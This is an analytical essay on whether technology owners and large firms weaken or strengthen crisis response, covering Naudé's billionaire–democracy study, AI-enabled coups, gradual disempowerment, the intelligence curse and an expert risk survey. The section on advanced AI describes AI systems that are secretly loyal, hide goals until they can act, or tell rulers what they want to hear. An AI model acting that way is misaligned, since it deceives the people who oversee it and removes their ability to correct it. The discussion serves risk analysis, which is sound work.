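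Naudé argues that technology firms turned to military work because commercial digital markets are saturated, and gives OpenAI's revenue as about $2 billion. AI companies' sales have since grown many times over, so a shortage of other customers no longer looks like a good explanation.

Technology owners' control over what people see could make it harder for societies to detect a crisis and later to mobilise against it. Officials often learn of a new disease or a failing dam from public reports, and people have to see and believe a warning before they will act on it. Cohen says that technology owners have used their networks to suppress facts and opinions they dislike, and that researchers at their companies risk dismissal for unwelcome findings. In 2025 the opinion editor of *The Washington Post* resigned after its owner, Jeff Bezos, told staff that the opinion pages would defend personal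 liberties and free markets and leave opposing views to other publications.

Naudé puts more weight on the business model. Many platforms profit from outrage and falsehood because these hold people's attention, and this erodes the shared facts on which democratic government depends. Naudé's claim that a handful of companies control nearly 90% of American media is less convincing. The companies named include Comcast, Disney and Fox, which are broadcasting and film groups, so the figure is poor evidence about the owners of technology platforms. In an emergency, control of a platform is most dangerous when the owner's interests conflict with those of the emergency services; otherwise, the platform can carry a flood warning to millions of people within minutes.

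Losing tax revenue and skilled staff would make it harder for governments to mobilise in a crisis and recover from it. Cohen describes wealth managers who exploit loopholes and differences between countries' tax laws, but does not estimate how much revenue governments lose. These methods are not limited to technology owners, since the heirs to a supermarket fortune can hire the same advisers.

Cohen reports that researchers, especially in computer science, have been moving steadily from non-profit institutions to companies whose contracts restrict what they can publish. Public agencies can also lose skills by buying what they once built. Cohen argues that if private firms design all the rockets, public research institutes will lose the ability to do so, and officials will have to rely on the firms' own data to supervise them. A health ministry that has rented its computing for twenty years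 could end up in the same position.

DOGE shows that governments can also lose staff much faster, through dismissals. But a company's laboratory can help a society do more. Two Google scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a model that predicts how proteins fold. Cohen sees this as a sign that basic science is moving into private hands, but vaccine designers can still use such a model if the company makes it available.

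Private refuges could weaken crisis prevention. Kemp argues that oligarchs put off acting when they can shield themselves, and this would apply to technology owners too. Cohen describes several projects that these owners and other investors have backed. Some promote the "network state", a federation of like-minded communities that would run their own territory using cryptocurrency, AI and other new technologies. Investors have tried to found such colonies on islands in Latin America and Oceania and on disputed land in the Balkans, mostly against the wishes of the host governments. In California, the backers of a planned city withdrew it from a local ballot in 2024. Musk wants settlements on Mars that would house hundreds of thousands of people within decades, while Bezos prefers giant space stations.

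Musk and Bezos present their space projects as a way to preserve humanity, but Cohen thinks they treat most people on Earth as a necessary sacrifice. None of these projects offers much of a refuge yet. Cohen points out that even a finished colony would need supplies, labour, energy, chips and AI models from outside. A founder whose fortune consists of shares in a cloud company would also lose most of it if the company's customers went out of business. Any rich person, not only a technology owner, can buy protection from smaller disasters, such as a second home in case of wildfire or a private doctor during an epidemic. The argument needs evidence that owners with refuges oppose disaster prevention more than owners without them, and Cohen offers none.

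### Naudé's study of billionaires and democracy

Naudé compares the rise of technology fortunes with the decline of democracy. The study's billionaire counts come from *Forbes*, and its measures of democracy come from the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the V-Dem Institute and Freedom House, which all assess countries regularly. Income figures come from the World Inequality Database, which shows the top 1% of Americans receiving 21% of pre-tax income in 2022, close to the 1920s level.

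*Forbes* counted 2,781 billionaires in 2024, about five times as many as at the start of the century, with a combined wealth of $14.2 trillion. The share who made their money in digital technology rose from 3% in 2001 to over 13% in 2024. These figures imply that the number of technology billionaires grew from fewer than 20 to more than 360. Inflation explains some of this growth, because a billion dollars in 2024 was worth about $565 million in 2001 dollars. But inflation affects every industry, so it can't explain why technology's share more than quadrupled.

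About 72% of the world's billionaires live in ten countries (Naudé counts Hong Kong separately from China). Naudé averaged these countries' EIU democracy scores, weighted by population, and found that the average fell significantly over the past decade while the number of billionaires rose. The table gives Naudé's overall judgement of each country, based on V-Dem and Freedom House.

| Country | Billionaires in 2024 | Democracy, 2004–2024 |
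|---|---|---|
| United States | 813 | Significant erosion |
| China | 406 | Established autocracy |
| India | 200 | Severe erosion |
| Germany | 132 | Stable |
| Russia | 120 | Consolidated autocracy |
| Italy | 73 | Minor erosion |
| Brazil | 69 | Significant erosion |
| Canada | 67 | Stable |
| Hong Kong | 67 | Collapse |
| United Kingdom | 55 | Minor stress |

The paper contains no test that could establish that billionaires erode democracy, although Naudé writes that it shows this. Any two quantities that move steadily over the same years will be strongly correlated. If the number of billionaires rises by 100 a year and the democracy score falls by 0.05 a year, the correlation is exactly −1, the strongest possible. Smartphone sales that grew by a fixed amount each year would correlate with the democracy score just as strongly. The influence could also run the other way, and Naudé argues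 that it partly does, because weaker democracy helps billionaires multiply.

The average is a poor guide to the West, Naudé's main subject, because China and India have about three-quarters of the ten countries' people and the United States has about 9%. A one-point fall in India's score lowers the average by almost 0.4, while the same fall in the United States' score lowers it by less than 0.1.

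Choosing the ten countries with the most billionaires also leaves no other countries to compare them with. Naudé mentions elected leaders who weakened democracy in Hungary, Bolivia and Ecuador, none of which is on the list. If democracy declined as much in countries with few billionaires, billionaires would be an unlikely cause. A proper test would follow many countries of both kinds, check whether technology fortunes grew before democracy declined, and allow for other causes such as recessions.

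Germany and Canada both have many billionaires and stable democracies, which counts against any simple version of the claim. Naudé's explanation is that their rich made their money mainly in industry, finance and retail, and that technology gives its owners more complete tools of control. This hypothesis is reasonable, and it makes the study relevant to technology owners in particular. But Germans and Canadians use the same American platforms as everyone else. If control over what people see caused most of the damage, their democracies should have been damaged too.

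The stability of Germany and Canada fits better with damage that comes through domestic politics, where a country's own technology owners have the most influence. Canada, for instance, bans companies from donating to federal parties. But both countries differ from the United States in many other ways, including their electoral systems and public broadcasters, and two countries are too few to show which difference matters.

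Hong Kong and Russia are harder to fit into Naudé's explanation. Hong Kong's fortunes come largely from property and finance, and its democracy collapsed after Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020. Many of Russia's richest men made their money in oil and metals, and Cohen places Russia close to the sultanistic type, in which oligarchs depend on the ruler.

### Divided owners and other causes of decline

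One reply to the critics is that technology owners are too divided to act as a class, and Cohen provides much of the evidence. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after Sam Altman, now its chief executive, rejected his attempt to take 51% of it. Meta later urged California's attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Bezos's newspaper has reported critically on Musk, and the two men's rocket companies compete for the same contracts.

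Cohen answers that ruling oligarchs have always fought one another. The investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel have backed Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman, and both helped recruit staff for DOGE. Andreessen is also a central figure in private group chats among Silicon Valley's elite. These ties connect the owners but do not show that they agree.

Rivalry between technology owners helps protect the public when a government can switch suppliers. In 2023 NASA chose Bezos's Blue Origin as a second supplier of Moon landers so that it would not have to rely on SpaceX alone. Rivalry helps much less when the owners want the same thing, such as low taxes on capital. In Turchin's theory, quarrels among the very rich are themselves a source of danger.

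A more serious objection is that democratic decline has other causes. Freedom House's 2024 report recorded an eighteenth consecutive year of falling global freedom, so the decline began in about 2006. Facebook opened to the general public only in September 2006, and the first iPhone went on sale in 2007. Platforms may have made the decline worse, but they are very unlikely to have started it.

Naudé also cites work by the political scientists Eli Rau and Susan Stokes, who link income inequality to the election of leaders who erode democracy. On their account, people whose living standards have stagnated become resentful and vote for such leaders, on the left or the right. This supports the general case against inequality but doesn't require technology owners to play any special part. Platforms that profit from outrage could still add to the resentment.

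The United States fits the critics' theory best, but even there an elected politician played a decisive part. DOGE was largely Musk's idea, but he needed President Trump's consent to carry it out. Their quarrel in June 2025 put about $22 billion of SpaceX's government contracts at risk.

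## The case that advanced AI could concentrate power beyond correction

Even after DOGE's dismissals, President Trump and Elon Musk needed a large staff of officials to run what remained of the federal government. Powerful people have always depended on others. Some researchers fear that advanced AI will end that dependence, because whoever controls it could use it to replace the officials, soldiers and workers whose cooperation rulers now need. If the people in charge then made a disastrous mistake, others might be unable to make them correct it.

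### What counts as extreme

Rose Hadshar, writing for 80,000 Hours, defines extreme power concentration as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future, with no effective oversight. The world is a long way from that. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and the largest economy produces only about a quarter of world output. Hadshar sets aside futures in which AI systems take power for themselves, although she expects many scenarios to involve both people and AI systems gaining power.

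*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) sets three conditions for such concentration. AI must let one actor or a small group acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

A case can meet one of these definitions and not the other. A government might use AI to rule most of humanity so securely that no one could remove it, while a few rival states stayed free. That would meet Stead and Hobbs's conditions but not Hadshar's, because the rivals would still make some important decisions. If a small group instead decided everything for ten years and then lost power, those years would meet Hadshar's definition but not Stead and Hobbs's, because the group's rule turned out to be reversible. Irreversibility, Stead and Hobbs's last condition,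 is what people fear most, but nobody could be sure of it until many attempts to reverse the new order had failed.

### What could drive it

Workers receive about half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, according to 80,000 Hours. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and company shares. If AI did most work more cheaply than people, much of that $50 trillion would go to whoever owned the AI and the equipment it ran on.

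Suppose the world produces 100 units of income, split equally between labour and capital. The richest 1% own 40% of the capital and earn 10% of the wages, while the poorest half own no capital and earn 20% of the wages. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Now suppose AI doubles total income to 200 units but cuts labour's share to 10%, leaving 20 units for wages and 180 for capital. The income of the richest 1% rises from 25 units (40% of 50 plus 10% of 50) to 74 units (40% of 180 plus 10% of 20).

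| Group | Income before | Share before | Income after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 25 | 25% | 74 | 37% |
| Middle 49% | 65 | 65% | 122 | 61% |
| Poorest half | 10 | 10% | 4 | 2% |

The poorest half lose 60% of their income even though the world produces twice as much. The middle group nearly double theirs, but only because they own a lot of capital in the example.

In general, a group that owns a fraction *c* of capital and earns a fraction *w* of wages receives *c*(1 − *L*) + *wL* of all income, where *L* is labour's share. As *L* falls to zero, the group's share approaches *c*. The richest 1% in the example can therefore never get more than 40%, and 1% of humanity is about 80 million people. A fall in labour's share makes societies much more unequal, but it does not by itself give a few people control of all the important decisions. Ownership or control would also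 have to become more concentrated. Control can be much more concentrated than ownership, as in companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes.

AI could also let small groups do things that now take huge workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Leaders of that many people have to persuade most of them that the work is acceptable, since they can resign, strike or talk to reporters. A few executives directing an AI workforce would not have to persuade anyone. Hadshar adds that AI would help some groups much more than others, because companies already use some models they have not released.

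The last driver is a lead gained by automating AI research. If AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones, progress could speed up sharply, a process known as an intelligence explosion. If capability doubles every year, a rival six months behind has about 71% of the leader's capability. If automated researchers cut the doubling time to one month, the same six-month delay would leave the rival with less than 2%. Capability isn't a single number, but the example shows how a small delay can become a large gap.

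Such a gap would shrink once progress slowed, unless the leader had used the time to secure its position. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a temporary leader could file patents on an unprecedented scale or shape national and international rules in its favour.

Nobody knows when any of this might happen. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. For the full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. Such similar questions should not produce answers 69 years apart, so neither date deserves much weight. The survey also came before most of the recent progress.

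### Five accounts of how it could happen

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe the most abrupt route to concentrated power in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a working population, which spreads power through society. If AI systems could do those jobs while obeying one person, that person could seize or keep power without winning anyone else over.

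The three authors see danger in government or military AI that puts a leader's orders above the law, in AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and in a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely culprits. They also think established democracies are at risk. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies today, so their case depends on AI changing that pattern. Researchers have built models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Hadshar describes these as basic and easy to detect.

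Someone has to plot a coup, so governments and developers can take precautions against plotters. Forethought recommends training AI to obey the law, auditing it for hidden loyalties and buying military AI from several suppliers. Hadshar points out that even a successful coup might not produce extreme power concentration, because no single government makes all the world's important decisions.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power to AI without anyone planning it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Once AI can do the work, firms that insist on human staff lose business to firms that don't, and governments face similar pressure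 from rival states. Companies that profit from automation spend some of the money lobbying for more automation. Institutions keep running, but as they need people less, they have less reason to serve them.

People might stay comfortable while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. It might leave no human in control, not even the rich, in which case it would not count as extreme power concentration in Hadshar's sense.

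*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of this kind assume that technology will keep advancing without interruption and that competition defeats those who resist it. The second assumption isn't always true, since rich countries have kept their bans on child labour for generations despite competition from places where children work.

In a series of essays in 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued that advanced AI could weaken rulers' incentive to look after their citizens. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their citizens because the state's money comes from oil. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago compares AI that can do most human work to coal or oil. He argues that only very wealthy organisations can produce it, and that a few of them will control it. A government that lives on taxes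 from such organisations has little financial reason to educate its people or keep them healthy. Drago said on the Limitless Podcast that powerful people might still care for everyone else, but would no longer have a strong economic incentive to do so.

People remain in charge throughout this process, unlike in gradual disempowerment, and nobody needs to break the law, as they would in a coup. There is also some hope in the oil comparison, because Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norway's government continued to need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI might remove that need.

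In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho deliberately explores an unlikely worst case. He describes three "amplifiers" that could turn ordinary automation into a catastrophe. In one, governments that fear falling behind China exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, finance them and shield them from competition. The companies use these advantages to buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and much else. They can also charge their customers more, because a firm that has dismissed its accountants and rebuilt its business around AI can't easily go back. The AI company can raise its price until it captures most of the firm's savings.

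In another amplifier, which resembles the intelligence curse, elites who no longer need workers undo the reforms that workers won. The third, a collapse in human skill, is unique to Carvalho. When a coding program improves from beating half of its human competitors to beating 85% of them, a student has less reason to learn programming. The next generation then has fewer good programmers, and the same program might beat 95% of them without improving. A country in that position would have few people who could repair a failed system by hand. Carvalho also gives a counterexample from Go, where players studied the program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and in 2023 a human player beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses.

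The fifth account comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who would gain from the trend. In January 2026 he published an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reports his warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Amodei describes two ways a few people could end up with it. First, autocrats today can be only as brutal as the people who carry out their orders will allow, and AI would remove that limit. Second, fortunes could grow so large that their owners steer government policy, while citizens whom the economy no longer needs have nothing to bargain with. Amodei includes AI companies among the possible offenders. He also thinks that AI may be only a year or two from building its own successors.

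The essay combines the dangers that the coup and intelligence-curse accounts treat separately. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei told the investor Nikhil Kamath he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power AI companies had gained, "almost by accident". The admission is more credible from him than from a rival, though a reputation for candour also helps Anthropic.

These accounts are less independent than they look, because Hadshar co-wrote the paper on coups, wrote the 80,000 Hours article and commented on Stead and Hobbs's draft. Carvalho works in a different field, but his essay is also an argument about the future, with little direct evidence to test it.

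### How people could lose the means of correction

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike stopped the trains and cut off the electricity. Kapp gave up within five days. If automated systems had run the ministries, the bank and the power stations for whoever held the passwords, people could have done much less to stop him by refusing to work.

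People use the same means against elected governments that handle a crisis badly. If a health ministry ignored repeated failures of its ambulance dispatch, ambulance crews could strike, officials could refuse to approve the contract, and voters could remove the government. The table shows why rulers respond to such pressure and how AI might weaken that pressure.

| Means of correction | Why rulers respond now | How AI could weaken it | Who makes the argument |
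|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Production and services stop | AI does the strikers' work | Kulveit and colleagues; Forethought; 80,000 Hours; Carvalho |
| Taxes | Governments need people to earn and spend | Most revenue comes from AI companies | Kulveit and colleagues; 80,000 Hours; Carvalho |
| Refusal by officials and soldiers | Orders have no effect unless people carry them out | Automated systems carry them out | Kulveit and colleagues; Forethought; Stead and Hobbs |
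| Protest and revolt | Unrest is costly and may spread to the army | Surveillance and automated forces stop it early | Kulveit and colleagues; 80,000 Hours; Carvalho |
| Votes | Politicians can lose office | Events outrun elections, and politicians rely on AI they can't check | Kulveit and colleagues; 80,000 Hours |

Votes differ from other checks on power because they don't depend directly on anyone's labour. A retired person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. But a president who loses an election leaves office partly because officials and soldiers would stop obeying one who stayed. If machines replaced them and kept obeying, the election result would be harder to enforce.

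Stead and Hobbs call the general problem, the public's loss of leverage, "human redundancy". Amodei also states it outright. Drago defines the intelligence curse by the motives of the powerful and only implies that the public loses leverage.

Most of these writers are concerned with tyranny or poverty, not epidemics or floods. Carvalho comes closest to a theory of crisis response. He opens his essay with Edmund Burke's remark that a state with no means of changing has no means of preserving itself. He argues that the upheaval of the Industrial Revolution made governments fear revolution, so they built public schools, pensions and healthcare to prevent it. On his account, governments developed this capacity to adapt because workers could threaten them.

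Concentrated control might help with some stages of a crisis. A small group with millions of AI workers could probably detect an outbreak, choose a plan and distribute vaccines faster than any present government. The greater danger is that the group might not learn from its mistakes. If the plan was wrong, the group itself would have to notice and admit it, and its AI advisers might tell it what it wanted to hear. Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that learning from failure is impossible by definition when a disaster permanently disempowers humanity.

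AI could also provide some of the protection that now depends on officials. Forethought wants AI systems to refuse illegal orders, and a system that did so reliably might be less vulnerable to bribes or threats than a general. But anyone who can retrain the system or change the law can stop it from refusing.

The best direct evidence that citizens can lose leverage comes from research on protest. Carvalho cites work by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This shows that AI can help an autocracy whose police are still human, but it provides little evidence about whether strikes or elections would lose their force in a democracy.

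### How experts rank the risk

Expert opinion is one substitute for evidence about something that has never happened. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

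"Power centralization" came fourth, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. The top three risks each scored 3.49, so the exact rank means little. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, or 11% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. When everyone chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8%.

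The study defined power centralization broadly, as AI concentrating power and resources in ways that spread benefits unfairly and increase inequality, so the 18% is not the chance that a small group takes permanent control. A financial loss of more than $100 billion, less than 0.1% of world output, also counted as catastrophic. At the other extreme, the same category included worldwide democratic collapse.

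Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. The panel disagreed more about power centralization than about risks with past cases to study, such as cybercrime. It also gave infrastructure providers comparatively little responsibility for AI risks, which is surprising because these companies own the computers that any AI workforce would run on.

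### Objections and replies

AI research may not speed itself up very much. A developer that automates its researchers still needs chips, electricity and time to run experiments. Hadshar accepts that the feedback could be weak, in which case no company would keep a large lead. That would remove much of the danger of a coup by an AI company and make it very unlikely that one company or country could outgrow the rest of the world. Hadshar thinks outgrowing the world would require starting with more than half of its output and keeping the technology from spreading. But weak feedback would not protect people's leverage at work. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence even without a sudden jump in capability.

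Competition might also keep power dispersed. Carvalho thought this more likely after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that matched leading American ones at much lower cost. If anyone can run capable AI cheaply, no company can coerce a country by threatening to withdraw it. Profits might then move to the businesses built on top of the models, much as Google and Amazon gained more from the internet than the companies that supplied its equipment. But competition would not help workers whom every firm wanted to replace, and Kulveit and colleagues see it as the main reason firms would replace them. Competition is a good defence against a single ruler, but it could speed up ordinary people's loss of leverage. Some researchers also argue that AI would be safer with few developers.

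Governments could tax the owners of AI and share out the money. In the example above, restoring the poorest half to their old 10% share of income would take 16 more units, which is affordable at about 9% of all income from capital. Carvalho doubts that elites who no longer needed workers would agree to pay it. Kulveit and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that people who live on state payments depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

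The example of pensioners partly answers both. They do little paid work, yet in most rich countries they receive large public payments, which governments rarely cut because pensioners vote. But these countries still need human workers, soldiers and officials. Owning capital might be safer than relying on annual payments. If the poorest half in the example owned 10% of the capital, they would receive 22 units, or 11% of all income, without needing a government to grant them an allowance. They would still need courts to protect their property from more powerful owners.

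Most powerful people have good reason to prevent extreme power concentration, because nearly all of them would lose if one small group won. Hadshar finds this somewhat reassuring, and Forethought argues that leaders who agree on safeguards early could keep one another in check. But they would have to see the danger in time, and some might respond by trying to seize power first. Hadshar also warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to take over. This shared interest protects least against gradual disempowerment, in which no one is seizing power and each owner gains by replacing a few more people with AI.

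## The case that large technology firms strengthen crisis response

Defenders of large technology firms think a state too weak to protect its people is the greater danger. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska argue that the American government stopped pursuing breakthroughs on the scale of the atomic bomb and the internet and left that work to the market. Karp runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to defence and intelligence agencies, and Zamiska is one of its executives. They want the state and the software industry to work together as closely as they did in the mid-twentieth century.

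Karp and Zamiska recount that shortly after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower's staff called the physicist Hans Bethe to the White House and had a plan to revive the American space programme within an hour. NASA opened the following year. Karp and Zamiska argue that such successes gave the government legitimacy, because voters forgive many failings in leaders who deliver growth and security. They doubt that today's politicians have the knowledge to do the same, and cite a 2023 survey in which only 1.3% of American state legislators were scientists or engineers.

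But NASA was a public agency, and so was the Defense Department body that funded the forerunner of the internet. The government set the goals and paid private contractors to do much of the work. This history supports a partnership in which the state stays in charge. Karp and Zamiska also don't claim that technology firms already play this role. They complain that a generation of talented engineers built photo-sharing and food-delivery apps instead.

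Palantir would gain from the partnership they propose. In April 2026 it posted a 22-point summary of the book, and the post had 32 million views within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). *Palantir faces criticism after publishing ideological manifesto* (Gülen, 2026) reports that Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, objected that the ideas closely match the company's commercial interests. That is a reason to look for support from people who would gain less, and economists have offered some.

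### Fixed costs and spare capacity

A satellite network or a large AI model costs nearly as much to build for one customer as for a hundred, so the cost per customer falls as more customers share it. Suppose a flood-forecasting system costs $1 billion to build and $2 million to adapt to each country. Few agencies would build it for themselves, because each would have to spend $1.002 billion. If one firm built it for a hundred agencies in different countries, the cost would be $12 million each.

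ITIF's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025) makes this argument most fully. ITIF is a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies. According to the report, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $227 billion on research and development in 2024, more than the federal government's budget for non-defence research. Investment in buildings and equipment has grown even faster. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will probably spend over $720 billion on it in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024 (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). The R Street Institute's *Putting American AI Innovation First in Antitrust* argues that AI needs so much data, computing power and energy that the firms developing it often need to be large.

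Most of this money has nothing to do with emergencies, but a data centre built to sell advertising can also run a model of an epidemic. The best example of a direct benefit is AlphaFold, the protein model that won Google's scientists a Nobel Prize. Google released its predictions for 200 million protein structures for free, so a vaccine laboratory in a poor country can use them without negotiating for access.

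Large firms can also hold spare capacity more cheaply. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of needing an emergency server on any given day. If every hospital keeps its own spare, they need 100 servers. If their emergencies are independent, a cloud company can cover all of them on more than 99.9% of days with only five. But a pandemic or a national cyberattack could leave all 100 hospitals needing a server on the same day, and the five spares would cover only five of them. Pooling therefore works badly in a national emergency unless the company can take servers away from less urgent customers.

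### Size and innovation

The economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote in 1942 that the large company had become "the most powerful engine" of progress. ITIF's *Schumpeter’s Vindication* (2025) explains that a large firm can pay for risky research out of its profits, and that market power lets it keep enough of the gains to make the research worthwhile. It also has a profitable position to lose if someone else invents a better product.

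Kenneth Arrow, another economist, argued the opposite in 1962. A monopolist that earns $80 million a year from an old product, and would earn $100 million from a better one, gains only $20 million a year by inventing it. A newcomer who took over the market would gain the whole $100 million. Schumpeter's followers can reply that if a newcomer is likely to invent the product anyway, the monopolist must choose between earning $100 million and earning nothing. Which argument applies therefore depends on whether the monopolist has a serious challenger. The leading firm usually has one in AI data centres, where the leader changes often, but TSMC faces a much weaker threat in advanced chipmaking.

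ITIF says that recent research largely vindicates Schumpeter, citing *Firm Size and Innovative Performance* (Bachmann and Kataishi, 2025). The paper combined 655 estimates from 95 studies, and about 77% of the estimates showed a positive link between firm size and innovation. The average partial correlation, which holds the other factors in each study constant, was about 0.13. Size therefore accounts for less than 2% (0.13 squared) of the variation those factors leave unexplained. The link was stronger for research budgets and patents than for new products, and weaker among firms that already innovated. The studies covered manufacturers and appeared between 1993 and 2017, so they provide little evidence on whether a trillion-dollar software company innovates more than one a tenth of its size.

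An older survey for the OECD, *Innovation, Firm Size and Market Structure*, found little general support for Schumpeter's view that large firms and concentrated markets promote innovation. Above a certain size, firms' research spending rose roughly in proportion to their size. But the survey found that size or concentration could help where each project had high costs that a firm could not recover if the project failed. Satellite networks and the largest AI models fit this description well. ITIF itself accepts that innovation tends to rise with concentration and then fall as a market approaches monopoly, which supports having several large firms rather than one.

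*In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (Jamison, 2026) adds evidence from mergers. In industries such as hard drives and cloud computing, mergers often coincided with more research or better results, and other firms often used a technology more widely after a large company acquired it. Jamison concludes that regulators who want to block a merger should have to prove it would do harm. David Teece, an economist who studies corporate strategy, similarly wants competition policy to put future innovation ahead of present efficiency.

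An invention helps a society in crisis, though, only if people can get it. *Captured Innovation* (2025) finds that IBM, AT&T and Google all withheld innovations while they dominated their markets. AT&T, for example, shelved a telephone answering machine that its laboratory built in the 1930s. A firm might likewise shelve a cheap backup system that would make customers less dependent on its main product.

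### Speed and a few capable partners

A company can redirect its engineers within hours, while a government department usually has to invite offers, compare them and justify its choice. GAO, which audits the American government for Congress, found that the median time this took the Defense Department for contracts above $250,000 fell from 41 days in 2019 to 32 days in 2022, as Federal News Network reports. For contracts above $50 million, it rose by 70 days. Procurement therefore takes months for large systems but not for the typical purchase. These figures count only from when the department asks for offers, so they leave out the time officials spend agreeing a budget and deciding what they need.

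A ministry can avoid much of this delay if, before an emergency, it signs a contract that lets it call on extra servers or engineers at a fixed price. Small firms can sign such contracts too, so a large firm's advantage lies more in how much it can supply than in how soon it can start.

Dealing with a few large firms also saves officials time. The three leading cloud companies have 61% of the world market, so officials worried about a newly discovered flaw could reach the suppliers of that share with three calls. If 60 equal firms shared the market, officials would need to make 37 calls. Each large firm can also repair its own systems for all its customers at once, although this causes correlated failure when a repair is faulty.

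Having few partners weakens the government's bargaining position. Sitaraman (2020), in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, argues that concentration leaves the state dependent on a handful of contractors and turns money meant for research into monopoly profits. An official with three possible suppliers can still make them compete for the contract, but only if switching between them is practical.

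### The rivalry with China

Many defenders of large technology firms see a conflict with China as the most important crisis to prepare for. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Mark Zuckerberg have answered calls to break up technology firms by pointing to Chinese competition. ITIF's *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* (2024) disputes a claim by Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, that past action against dominant American companies had produced more innovation. ITIF's *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security* (2025) adds that the Chinese state funds its national champions, whereas the United States relies on private research.

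Chinese firms make over 80% of the world's solar equipment, which ITIF attributes to years of selling below cost with the help of subsidies. A country that loses an industry in this way may be unable to get essential parts during a war. A company with Amazon's profits can survive a ten-year price war that would put start-ups out of business.

ITIF overstates the imbalance, however. It compares the five American firms' $227 billion with more than $450 billion that it says the Chinese government allocated to research in 2023. That figure is close to China's official total for all research that year, most of which companies paid for. The American lead in AI computing is also large enough to survive a break-up of Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. If regulators split Google in half, each half would still own more than twice as much as all Chinese companies together.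 But the split could slow the training of the largest models, which need many chips working together.

Sitaraman thinks the champions are less loyal than their defenders suppose. Apple made its phones in China, Microsoft built a version of Windows for the Chinese government, and Google planned a censored search engine for China but later dropped it. He argues that in a market with many smaller firms, some would avoid China altogether and so be safe from its pressure. He concedes that, in theory, firms with thin profits might need Chinese customers more than a monopolist does. The Biden administration also favoured competition. Its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in 2021 that American technology leadership had to rest on competition, "not on concentration" (quoted in Laskai and Foster, 2024).

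The argument is about countries that have champions, whichever side is right. The ministry whose ambulance dispatch failed is in a mid-sized country with no cloud giant of its own, so an American champion is still a foreign supplier to it.

### Founder control

Shareholders may abandon an expensive project before it pays off, but a founder with a majority of the votes can carry on. SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026, is now the largest example. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has about 42% of the claim on its profits but more than 80% of the votes. About 10% of companies going public in the United States in 2000 gave some shares more votes than others, compared with about 35% in 2025. Karp and Zamiska chart a "founder premium" by comparing returns at founder-led companies with returns at others from 1990 to 2014. Such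 comparisons can make founders look better than they are, because those who do badly tend to lose their jobs or their companies.

ITIF's examples suggest that large profits matter more than a founder's voting control in funding risky projects. Amazon's devices division, which makes the Alexa voice assistant, lost over $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Microsoft has funded an unproven approach to quantum computing since 2005. Neither company has a controlling founder. Alphabet does, but its share price rose 6% after it revealed heavy losses on experimental projects in 2016, so there was little need to overrule its other shareholders.

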